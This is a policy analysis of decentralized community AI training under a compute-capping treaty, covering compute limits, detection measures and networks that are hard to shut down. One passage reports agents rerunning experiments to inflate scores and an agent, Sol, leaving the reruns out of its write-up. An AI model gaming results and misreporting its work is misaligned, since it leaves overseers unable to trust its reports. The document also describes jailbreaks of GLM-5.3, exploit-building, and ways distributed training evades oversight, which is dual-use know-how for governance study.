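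DeepSeek also used more compute than the treaty would allow. Turning V3 into R1 took roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the MIRI cap, and the whole series of improvements took about nine times the cap. A community could come closer to that total if successive groups each trained the model a little, since the cap applies to each run separately.

A model learns most of its general knowledge in pretraining, and it is hard to add much more afterward. Updating an old model on several years of science and software would take far more text than a typical post-training run uses. Post-training works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It also works well for changing how a model behaves, including whether it refuses a request, and for improving one narrow skill. A gain of zero to 5 points overall seems reasonable for a competent community, with larger gains in whatever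 field it concentrates on.

#### Hardware for large models

Post-training all of a model's parameters takes 24 times as much memory as running the model at 4 bits per parameter:

| Model | Memory to train all parameters | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.4 terabytes | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 terabytes | 101 |
| Kimi K3 | 34 terabytes | 420 |

Volunteers could avoid most of this by keeping the original weights unchanged and training a small adapter, much as hobbyists do with image models. But each volunteer who trained Kimi K3 or generated answers with it would still need about 20 H100s, so a community without data-centre hardware would have to use a smaller model.

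In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year. Qwen 3.5 Flash fits that pattern, having reached 145 eleven months after the frontier did. A model of its size takes up 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which fits on a gaming card. A community working entirely at home might therefore start at about 145 or 150 instead of the low 160s. But companies make most of these small models by distilling large ones, and fewer new small models would appear if the companies stopped publishing.

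### If the treaty freezes the frontier

So far the gap has been between two groups that were both improving. If companies kept training larger models but stopped publishing them, a community with a 2026 model would fall behind by 19 points a year, minus any improvement it could make itself. By the end of 2028 the gap would be close to 50 points.

A treaty like MIRI's would stop both groups. Companies could keep running the models they had and post-train them within the same cap as everyone else, so the best closed model might stay only slightly above 174, with the best open one perhaps 10 points lower. A cap on everyone would therefore leave open models much closer to the frontier than a ban on publishing alone would, although open models would be weaker than they might otherwise have become.

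Models trained from scratch could still improve if research continued. A group limited to 10^24 FLOP would need to wait two years to match a model that now takes 10^26 if efficiency improved at Epoch's rate of tenfold a year, and almost ten years at Gundlach's rate.

The slower rates become more likely once compute stops growing. Epoch's February article describes experiments in which the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending that trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold. If this is right, much of the apparent progress came from applying a few ideas at increasing scale, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the gains would have been much smaller without the growth in compute. The evidence is thin, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP.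 Capabilities also rose quickly in 2025, when training compute grew little, and Epoch thinks better data is the more likely reason for the rise.

Under a freeze, communities could keep improving their data by using the best public models to write, filter and grade training text for new ones. This should work until the new models are nearly as capable as the ones producing the text. Scores for models trained within the cap might therefore rise from 130 towards 150 within a few years, then rise more slowly. Going past the low 160s would take new ideas, and the MIRI agreement would restrict research aimed at finding them.

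### Small teams with AI agents

A community has few full-time researchers, so AI agents that could do research would help it more than they would help a large company. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of whether agents can invent training methods. Epoch chose a recent paper that the agents had never seen. The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch then gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access, and asked them to develop a better one.

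Neither agent invented a method comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training. At equal training time it achieved 15%, and Sol seems to have done this by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not help. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their results. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up.

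Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did better but still did not match SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty.

A small group could afford the same experiment, since 3,000 hours on an H100 would cost $7,500 at $2.50 an hour. Checking the results would be harder for the group, because it took Epoch's researchers careful work. A community that trusted its agents' reports without checking them might use months of volunteers' electricity on a method that didn't work.

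Agents are more useful for applying known methods. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) reports on PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can post-train small open models without help. The best score rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 in about six months, but was still well below what human developers achieve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that models' AI research skills are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Owen and Bye also expect progress, noting that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

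All these agents run on closed models, whose owners could refuse to help with an illegal project. Open models are weaker at this kind of work, but under a freeze they would be available indefinitely. They could already do much of the programming, data preparation and monitoring of training runs, which might let five skilled people do the work of fifteen or twenty. That would do more to improve a community's chance of reaching the top of its range than to raise the top itself. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that compute and real-world data may limit progress even after agents' judgement improves, and a community would have very little of either to spare.

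### Dangers at these levels

The evidence of danger from current open models is clearest for hacking. On the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, scores 160, the highest of any open model. GPT-5.4 scores 157, GPT-5.5 scores 162, and the best closed models have reached 171. Open models trail closed ones by 6 to 7 months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of 4 to 7 months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest American models.

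A model some months behind can still do serious harm. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, publishes the code for security fixes before users receive the update, and GLM-5.3 worked backwards from those fixes to the flaws. It built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 of computing power each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read a victim's files and steal saved passwords.

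Safeguards do little to prevent this. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the comparison, but Epoch's Firefox experiment independently supports their main claim that the model can build complete attacks. Fasano and colleagues add that defenders can use the same abilities.

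A community model trained from scratch would be far from this level. With a score of 110 to 130, it would resemble the models of 2023 and 2024, which could explain known attacks and write simple code but could not break into well-maintained software on their own. Even Qwen 3.5 Flash, at 145, is well short of GLM-5.3. A relocated laboratory might come close to GLM-5.3 with 10^25 FLOP and excellent post-training. Community post-training would start from GLM-5.3, and a group that concentrated on hacking could probably improve the model's hacking skills within the MIRI cap, because a program can check whether an attack worked.

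A release limit adopted now would therefore come too late to keep models like GLM-5.3 out of circulation, but it could still stop companies from publishing the next generation, such as an open equivalent of the closed models that score 171. Delay is valuable against hacking because it gives developers time to fix flaws. Before comparable models were widely available, Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. An open model that was no longer improved would become less useful to attackers as developers fixed the flaws it can find and delivered updates faster. Time helps much less against biological weapons, because people's vulnerability to them cannot be fixed the way software flaws can. An open model able to help build one would stay dangerous for as long as copies of it survived.

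## How a treaty could detect and limit community training

A community run needs many machines, and each has an owner who bought the hardware, heard about the project and connected to it. Authorities could look for evidence at each step. How much they found would depend on who was doing the training, because a volunteer network has little money and relies on strangers, while a well-funded secret developer buys its own chips, spreads them across many small sites and hires staff. The secret developer's approach is distributed training but not community training. Treaty designers worry about it most because such a developer could afford to go far beyond the cap and might have government backing.

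Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a MIRI study, concludes from simulations well beyond the scale of any actual run that training spread over many small sites could exceed every compute threshold now proposed or in law. Rahman then rates six countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Effect on private developers | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
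|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold for registration | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Rahman's ratings are judgements made with a well-funded developer in mind. Traffic monitoring rates poorly because most traffic is encrypted and a training node may send no more data than a busy household. Slowing connections would hamper a training network, but it would also disrupt video calls for everyone.

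### Tracking chips

The MIRI agreement would track new AI chips from the factory until they were installed in a declared facility. Governments would list the chips in registered clusters, update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would stay on the list until inspectors had certified its destruction. A university laboratory would therefore have regular paperwork and could not make quick repairs by swapping parts with a neighbouring laboratory.

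A chip registry is probably the strongest measure against a secret developer. Training across many sites wastes computing power, so the developer would need more chips than for a conventional run, and each missing chip would be a clue. But a registry depends on an accurate first count. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

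The registry would leave out most of the volunteers' gaming cards. Under the agreement, governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, and a gaming card is well below that. The annex that defines an AI chip could include gaming cards, but then tens of millions of people who play games or edit video would need permission to sell an old computer. Governments would also have no record of who owns the cards already sold.

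Future chips could report roughly where they are. In one proposal, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres, allowing for the round trip. Rahman expects location checks to lead authorities to individual sites. That seems optimistic, because timing may show which country a chip is in but not which building. A large group of chips that stopped replying would be a more useful warning. Most existing chips can't do this, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand a state's attempts to defeat them.

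Inspectors could also check what registered chips are doing. MIRI describes a classifier that recognizes training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading the chip's data. The classifier would make it hard for owners of monitored servers to lend them to a run like Covenant-72B, but it wouldn't detect training on an unmonitored gaming card in someone's home.

Cloud companies are responsible for the chips they rent out. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes these companies as a "first line of detection", but they would have to share records to catch a customer who splits a training run among several of them. Sharing records would expose lawful customers' business to competing cloud companies. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that work on customer checks is moving too slowly.

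### Limiting memory as well as speed

Under the original MIRI agreement, only a cluster's speed determined whether it had to be registered. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a small unregistered site using them could hold a larger model and lose less efficiency. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a second limit, which requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

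MIRI said in April that the change would nearly double a secret developer's costs. By May, Rahman's estimate was an increase of about 50%. Both estimated that the developer would need about five times as many sites, which may matter more than the money because every extra site needs premises, equipment and someone to look after it.

The memory limit would change little for volunteers, because a home with one or two gaming cards is far below it and the original definition already covered large networks of homes.

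Rahman rates the burden on lawful users as low and says that a standard eight-chip server, with 640 gigabytes, would not need registration. That is true of servers with H100s, but a server with eight B200s has more than 1,400 gigabytes and also exceeds the speed limit, so a department that bought one would have to keep it in a declared facility. The burden would grow with each generation of chips unless the Technical Body raised the thresholds. The new rule also affects people who only run models. Kimi K3 takes up 1,560 gigabytes, so any cluster that could hold it in accelerator memory would need registration, including some that the original definition left out.

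### Recruiting strangers without being noticed

A volunteer project has to tell people what it is training and how to join. Inspectors can read the same announcement, and can join too. Suppose each of n participants has an independent chance p of reporting the project. The chance that at least one does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each participant has a one in a thousand chance of informing on the project, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with 100 participants and 63% with 1,000. It is 96% with 3,200, roughly the number of gaming cards that could reach the MIRI ban's compute threshold in 100 days. The one in a thousand figure is only an illustration, and people who join for a cause may be less likely to inform. But nobody could vet thousands of strangers, and some of them would probably be inspectors.

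A secret project can recruit only people its members already trust, and it cannot advertise for replacements when members lose interest. A hundred gaming cards running for 100 days would provide only 3% of the computation needed to reach the MIRI ban threshold. A volunteer network would therefore struggle to stay hidden if it were large enough to reach that threshold. A smaller group with data-centre chips would find it easier, which is another reason to track those chips first.

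Inspectors may find a project and still be unable to stop it. File-sharing networks have operated openly for decades, and an informer may know the other participants only by pseudonyms. Reading public announcements does not harm lawful users. Undercover inspections could, because legal projects recruit in the same forums and some of their members would leave if they suspected one another.

### Coordination servers and payments

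All the large community runs so far have depended on a few central servers to admit participants, check their work or distribute the model. A court could order a company to close these servers and hand over the logs, which would help investigators identify the participants. This would be quick and cheap, and would do little harm to other people if the order named a particular project.

It would fail against a true peer-to-peer network, in which the nodes find each other and divide up the work themselves. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training project had fully achieved this, though some aimed to. A government might respond by banning the coordination software, but that software also has lawful uses. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, see distributed training as a promising option for Europe, where computing power is limited and scattered among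 many sites. A broad ban would put their plan at risk even if every run stayed within the cap.

Payments also make community training easier to detect and limit. Token payments leave a record on a public blockchain, which investigators could match with exchanges' customer records. The network that issues the tokens may also have people in charge. When Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, three people jointly controlled upgrades to the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the group and had suspended token payments to Covenant's projects. Steeves denied having the power to suspend them, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Whoever was right, a government could have summoned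 the three people who controlled upgrades.

Unpaid volunteers leave no such trail. Blocking a whole token would also punish the lawful projects that use it. Financial investigation works better against a secret developer, who has to pay for chips, buildings and staff. Rahman recommends auditing suspicious purchases much as banks and police look for money launderers, who also split large sums into small ones. A volunteer who bought a graphics card two years ago to play games would not appear in this kind of audit.

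### Whistleblowers and inspections

A secret developer with hundreds of sites would need technicians to install and repair the equipment, and any of them could report the developer. Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and protects them from retaliation. The Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would do the same for violations of chip export rules.

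Volunteers in a community project look after their own machines, so there are no hired technicians to blow the whistle. Rewards would also be small, because 30% of a hobbyist's fine is not much money. Governments could pay a fixed sum instead, though that might attract false reports about neighbours and rival researchers. Whistleblowing works worst against a state, which can keep its technicians in a closed facility and imprison the ones who talk.

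A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. There is a precedent in the New START nuclear arms treaty, which let the United States and Russia inspect each other's bases up to 18 times a year. Evidence from one training site could expose the rest, so even a few inspections might be enough to uncover a secret developer. Rahman advises inspecting the suspected sites at the same time, because training runs that use newer methods can continue after losing some nodes.

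Eighteen inspections a year would reach few of the homes in a network of 3,000. Police would have to search the homes, and in most democracies they would need a warrant for each search. A judge might reasonably doubt that contributing one gaming graphics card justifies searching a family's home. Prosecuting only the organizers seems fairer and more effective, since few people have the skills to replace them.

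### The dispute over compute thresholds

Even if authorities can catch some violators, compute thresholds may be the wrong rule to enforce. In autumn 2024 the American policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that they would not last. A fixed threshold catches smaller and smaller developers as computing gets cheaper. If governments raise the threshold to exempt those developers, the models below it still become more capable as training methods improve. Decentralized training also creates a problem for rules that make data centres identify their large customers, because anyone who wants to avoid the rule can use the threshold to work out how finely to divide a run. Ball warned of a "War on Drugs" dynamic in which attempts at control drive AI development into hiding.

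Ball thought a project like Folding@home was unlikely, and did not know whether training would work across data centres with different owners or different kinds of chip. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B have since shown that such training works, though at a modest scale.

His argument about costs is still current in Washington. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said on 30 November 2026 that the proposed 10²⁵-FLOP threshold could favour rich laboratories over smaller ones. The MIRI agreement would start monitoring at a thousandth of that level.

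Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* raises a related problem. Total training FLOP is a poor measure of what a model can do, because training a model to reason can improve it far more than the same amount of additional pretraining. The MIRI agreement partly accounts for this by setting a lower cap on post-training.

Dividing a training run does not make it legal under the MIRI agreement, but MIRI concedes that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". Ball's objection therefore still applies to enforcement, though not to the wording of the rule.

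Kryś and colleagues expect decentralized training to spread capabilities and make runs harder to detect. But they point out that it changes how developers use computing power without reducing how much they need, so export controls on chips remain useful. Training over the internet is also less efficient, which strengthens their case. They suggest also considering memory speed and the networking equipment inside each node when setting controls.

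Transformer's 2025 article was the most optimistic about detection. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told it that fears about losing track of chips were overstated because so few companies could train a frontier model. The article also expected small sites to need conspicuous new fibre-optic cables, but a run just above 10^24 FLOP would not need them. It warned that a shift to reinforcement learning might change these conclusions.

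To prevent only the dangerous training runs, a treaty needs to control only the hardware that can produce them, which for now is a small part of the world's computers. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, takes the most sceptical view of such control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes his argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control over computers, which he considers unrealistic at best. He would be right if a treaty had to prevent every forbidden run.

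How long this remains true depends mostly on how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls threefold each year, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about 5 chips after one year, 2 after two years and less than one H100 after three to give the same protection. At Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold a year, the limit would have to drop to the level of one gaming card in two years. Scher and colleagues use this reasoning to justify restricting research, and say it would be wrong to monitor people's home computers even if it worked. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that nobody may know when enforcement has become impossible, and recommends that governments act early. Decentralized training makes the problem worse, but falling compute requirements would eventually undermine a fixed threshold even if every run took place in one building.

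### Stopping a network that nobody controls

A company can stop a model in its own data centre by cutting the power, but a model on a network with many owners stops only if enough of them switch off at about the same time. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, considers this difficulty the most serious long-term risk of decentralized training, although he runs Pluralis, a company that develops it. If the model earned money, participants would lose income by leaving, and newcomers would have a reason to replace them.

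Duplicate copies make such a network hard to shut down piece by piece. Suppose a model is split into five stages, with 15 nodes holding a copy of each, and police seize 80% of the nodes at random. The chance of losing all 15 copies of any given stage is 0.8^15, or 3.5%, so the chance that all five stages survive is 0.965^5, or about 84%. The surviving network would be much slower, but the model would be complete. If police seized 95% of the nodes, the chance of all five stages surviving would fall to about 4%, though anyone with saved copies of the missing stages could restore them.

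Long suggests that outsiders could stop a dangerous training run by joining it in large numbers and submitting bad updates. But the better a network is at rejecting bad updates, the less this would achieve, whether the updates come from vandals or the authorities. Sabotaging training would also not stop a finished model from running.

So far, a company could have ended each of the main community runs. Kryś and colleagues note that even when weights are open, governments can still intervene through the expensive hardware needed to run models at scale. A peer-to-peer network could remove that option by letting people jointly run a model that none of them could run alone. Long cites Petals, a volunteer system that ran a 70-billion-parameter model over the internet at up to six tokens per second, which is slow but fast enough for a conversation.

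### Models that no participant can extract

Pluralis wants its participants to share the income from a model, which they cannot do if one of them can copy the whole model and sell it more cheaply. Giving each node only one stage of the model makes copying harder, but a participant could leave and rejoin repeatedly, collect every stage and assemble the full model.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* describes a defence in which the network regularly changes neighbouring stages in ways that cancel out. If one stage ends by multiplying its signal by a matrix V and the next begins by multiplying it by U, the network picks a random invertible matrix T and replaces V with VT and U with T⁻¹U. The result is the same, because VT × T⁻¹U = VU. To illustrate with single numbers, if V is 6 and U is 0.5, their product is 3. If T is 2, the new values are 12 and 0.25, and the product is still 3. But someone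 who combined the old 6 with the new 0.25 would get 1.5, and a model full of such errors would produce nonsense.

Pluralis tested the method on two models with up to about 1 billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text practically as accurately as before. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched stages took at least 60% as much training text as training a new one from scratch. The protection depends on no group controlling more than a small share of the nodes, since anyone who held every stage at the same moment would have the whole model. It would not stop customers from training a smaller model on the answers they received.

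A model like this is not an open-weight model, even if its code and training data are public. Nobody can download it, run it privately or modify it without the network's agreement, and users pay for access. A release limit would not apply because nobody publishes the weights, but a training cap still would. People who want open models so that they don't depend on a provider would still depend on one, as customers of a network instead of a company.

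Long argues that such networks would reduce the risks of advanced AI overall, partly because they would spread ownership among many people and countries. The training data and design would be public, so nobody could secretly build in harmful behaviour. A criminal could not strip out the safeguards because no one would have the full weights to modify.

The last point is the most convincing, since people routinely remove safeguards from open-weight models. The claim about hidden behaviour is much weaker, because a participant could submit updates that teach the model to misbehave in rare situations, and outside researchers could not examine the complete model to find the problem. Ownership might not be spread widely either. Long would allocate it according to the computing power each participant contributes, and he acknowledges that those with more would have more influence. The dispute at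 Bittensor suggests that a few founders can also keep a good deal of power over a network that is supposed to have no owner.

Long compares these networks with companies racing to build ever larger models behind closed doors, and a public project with many owners has real attractions by comparison. But if a treaty also stopped the companies, the alternative to a forbidden community run would be no run at all. The network would then be adding a powerful model that might be impossible to switch off.
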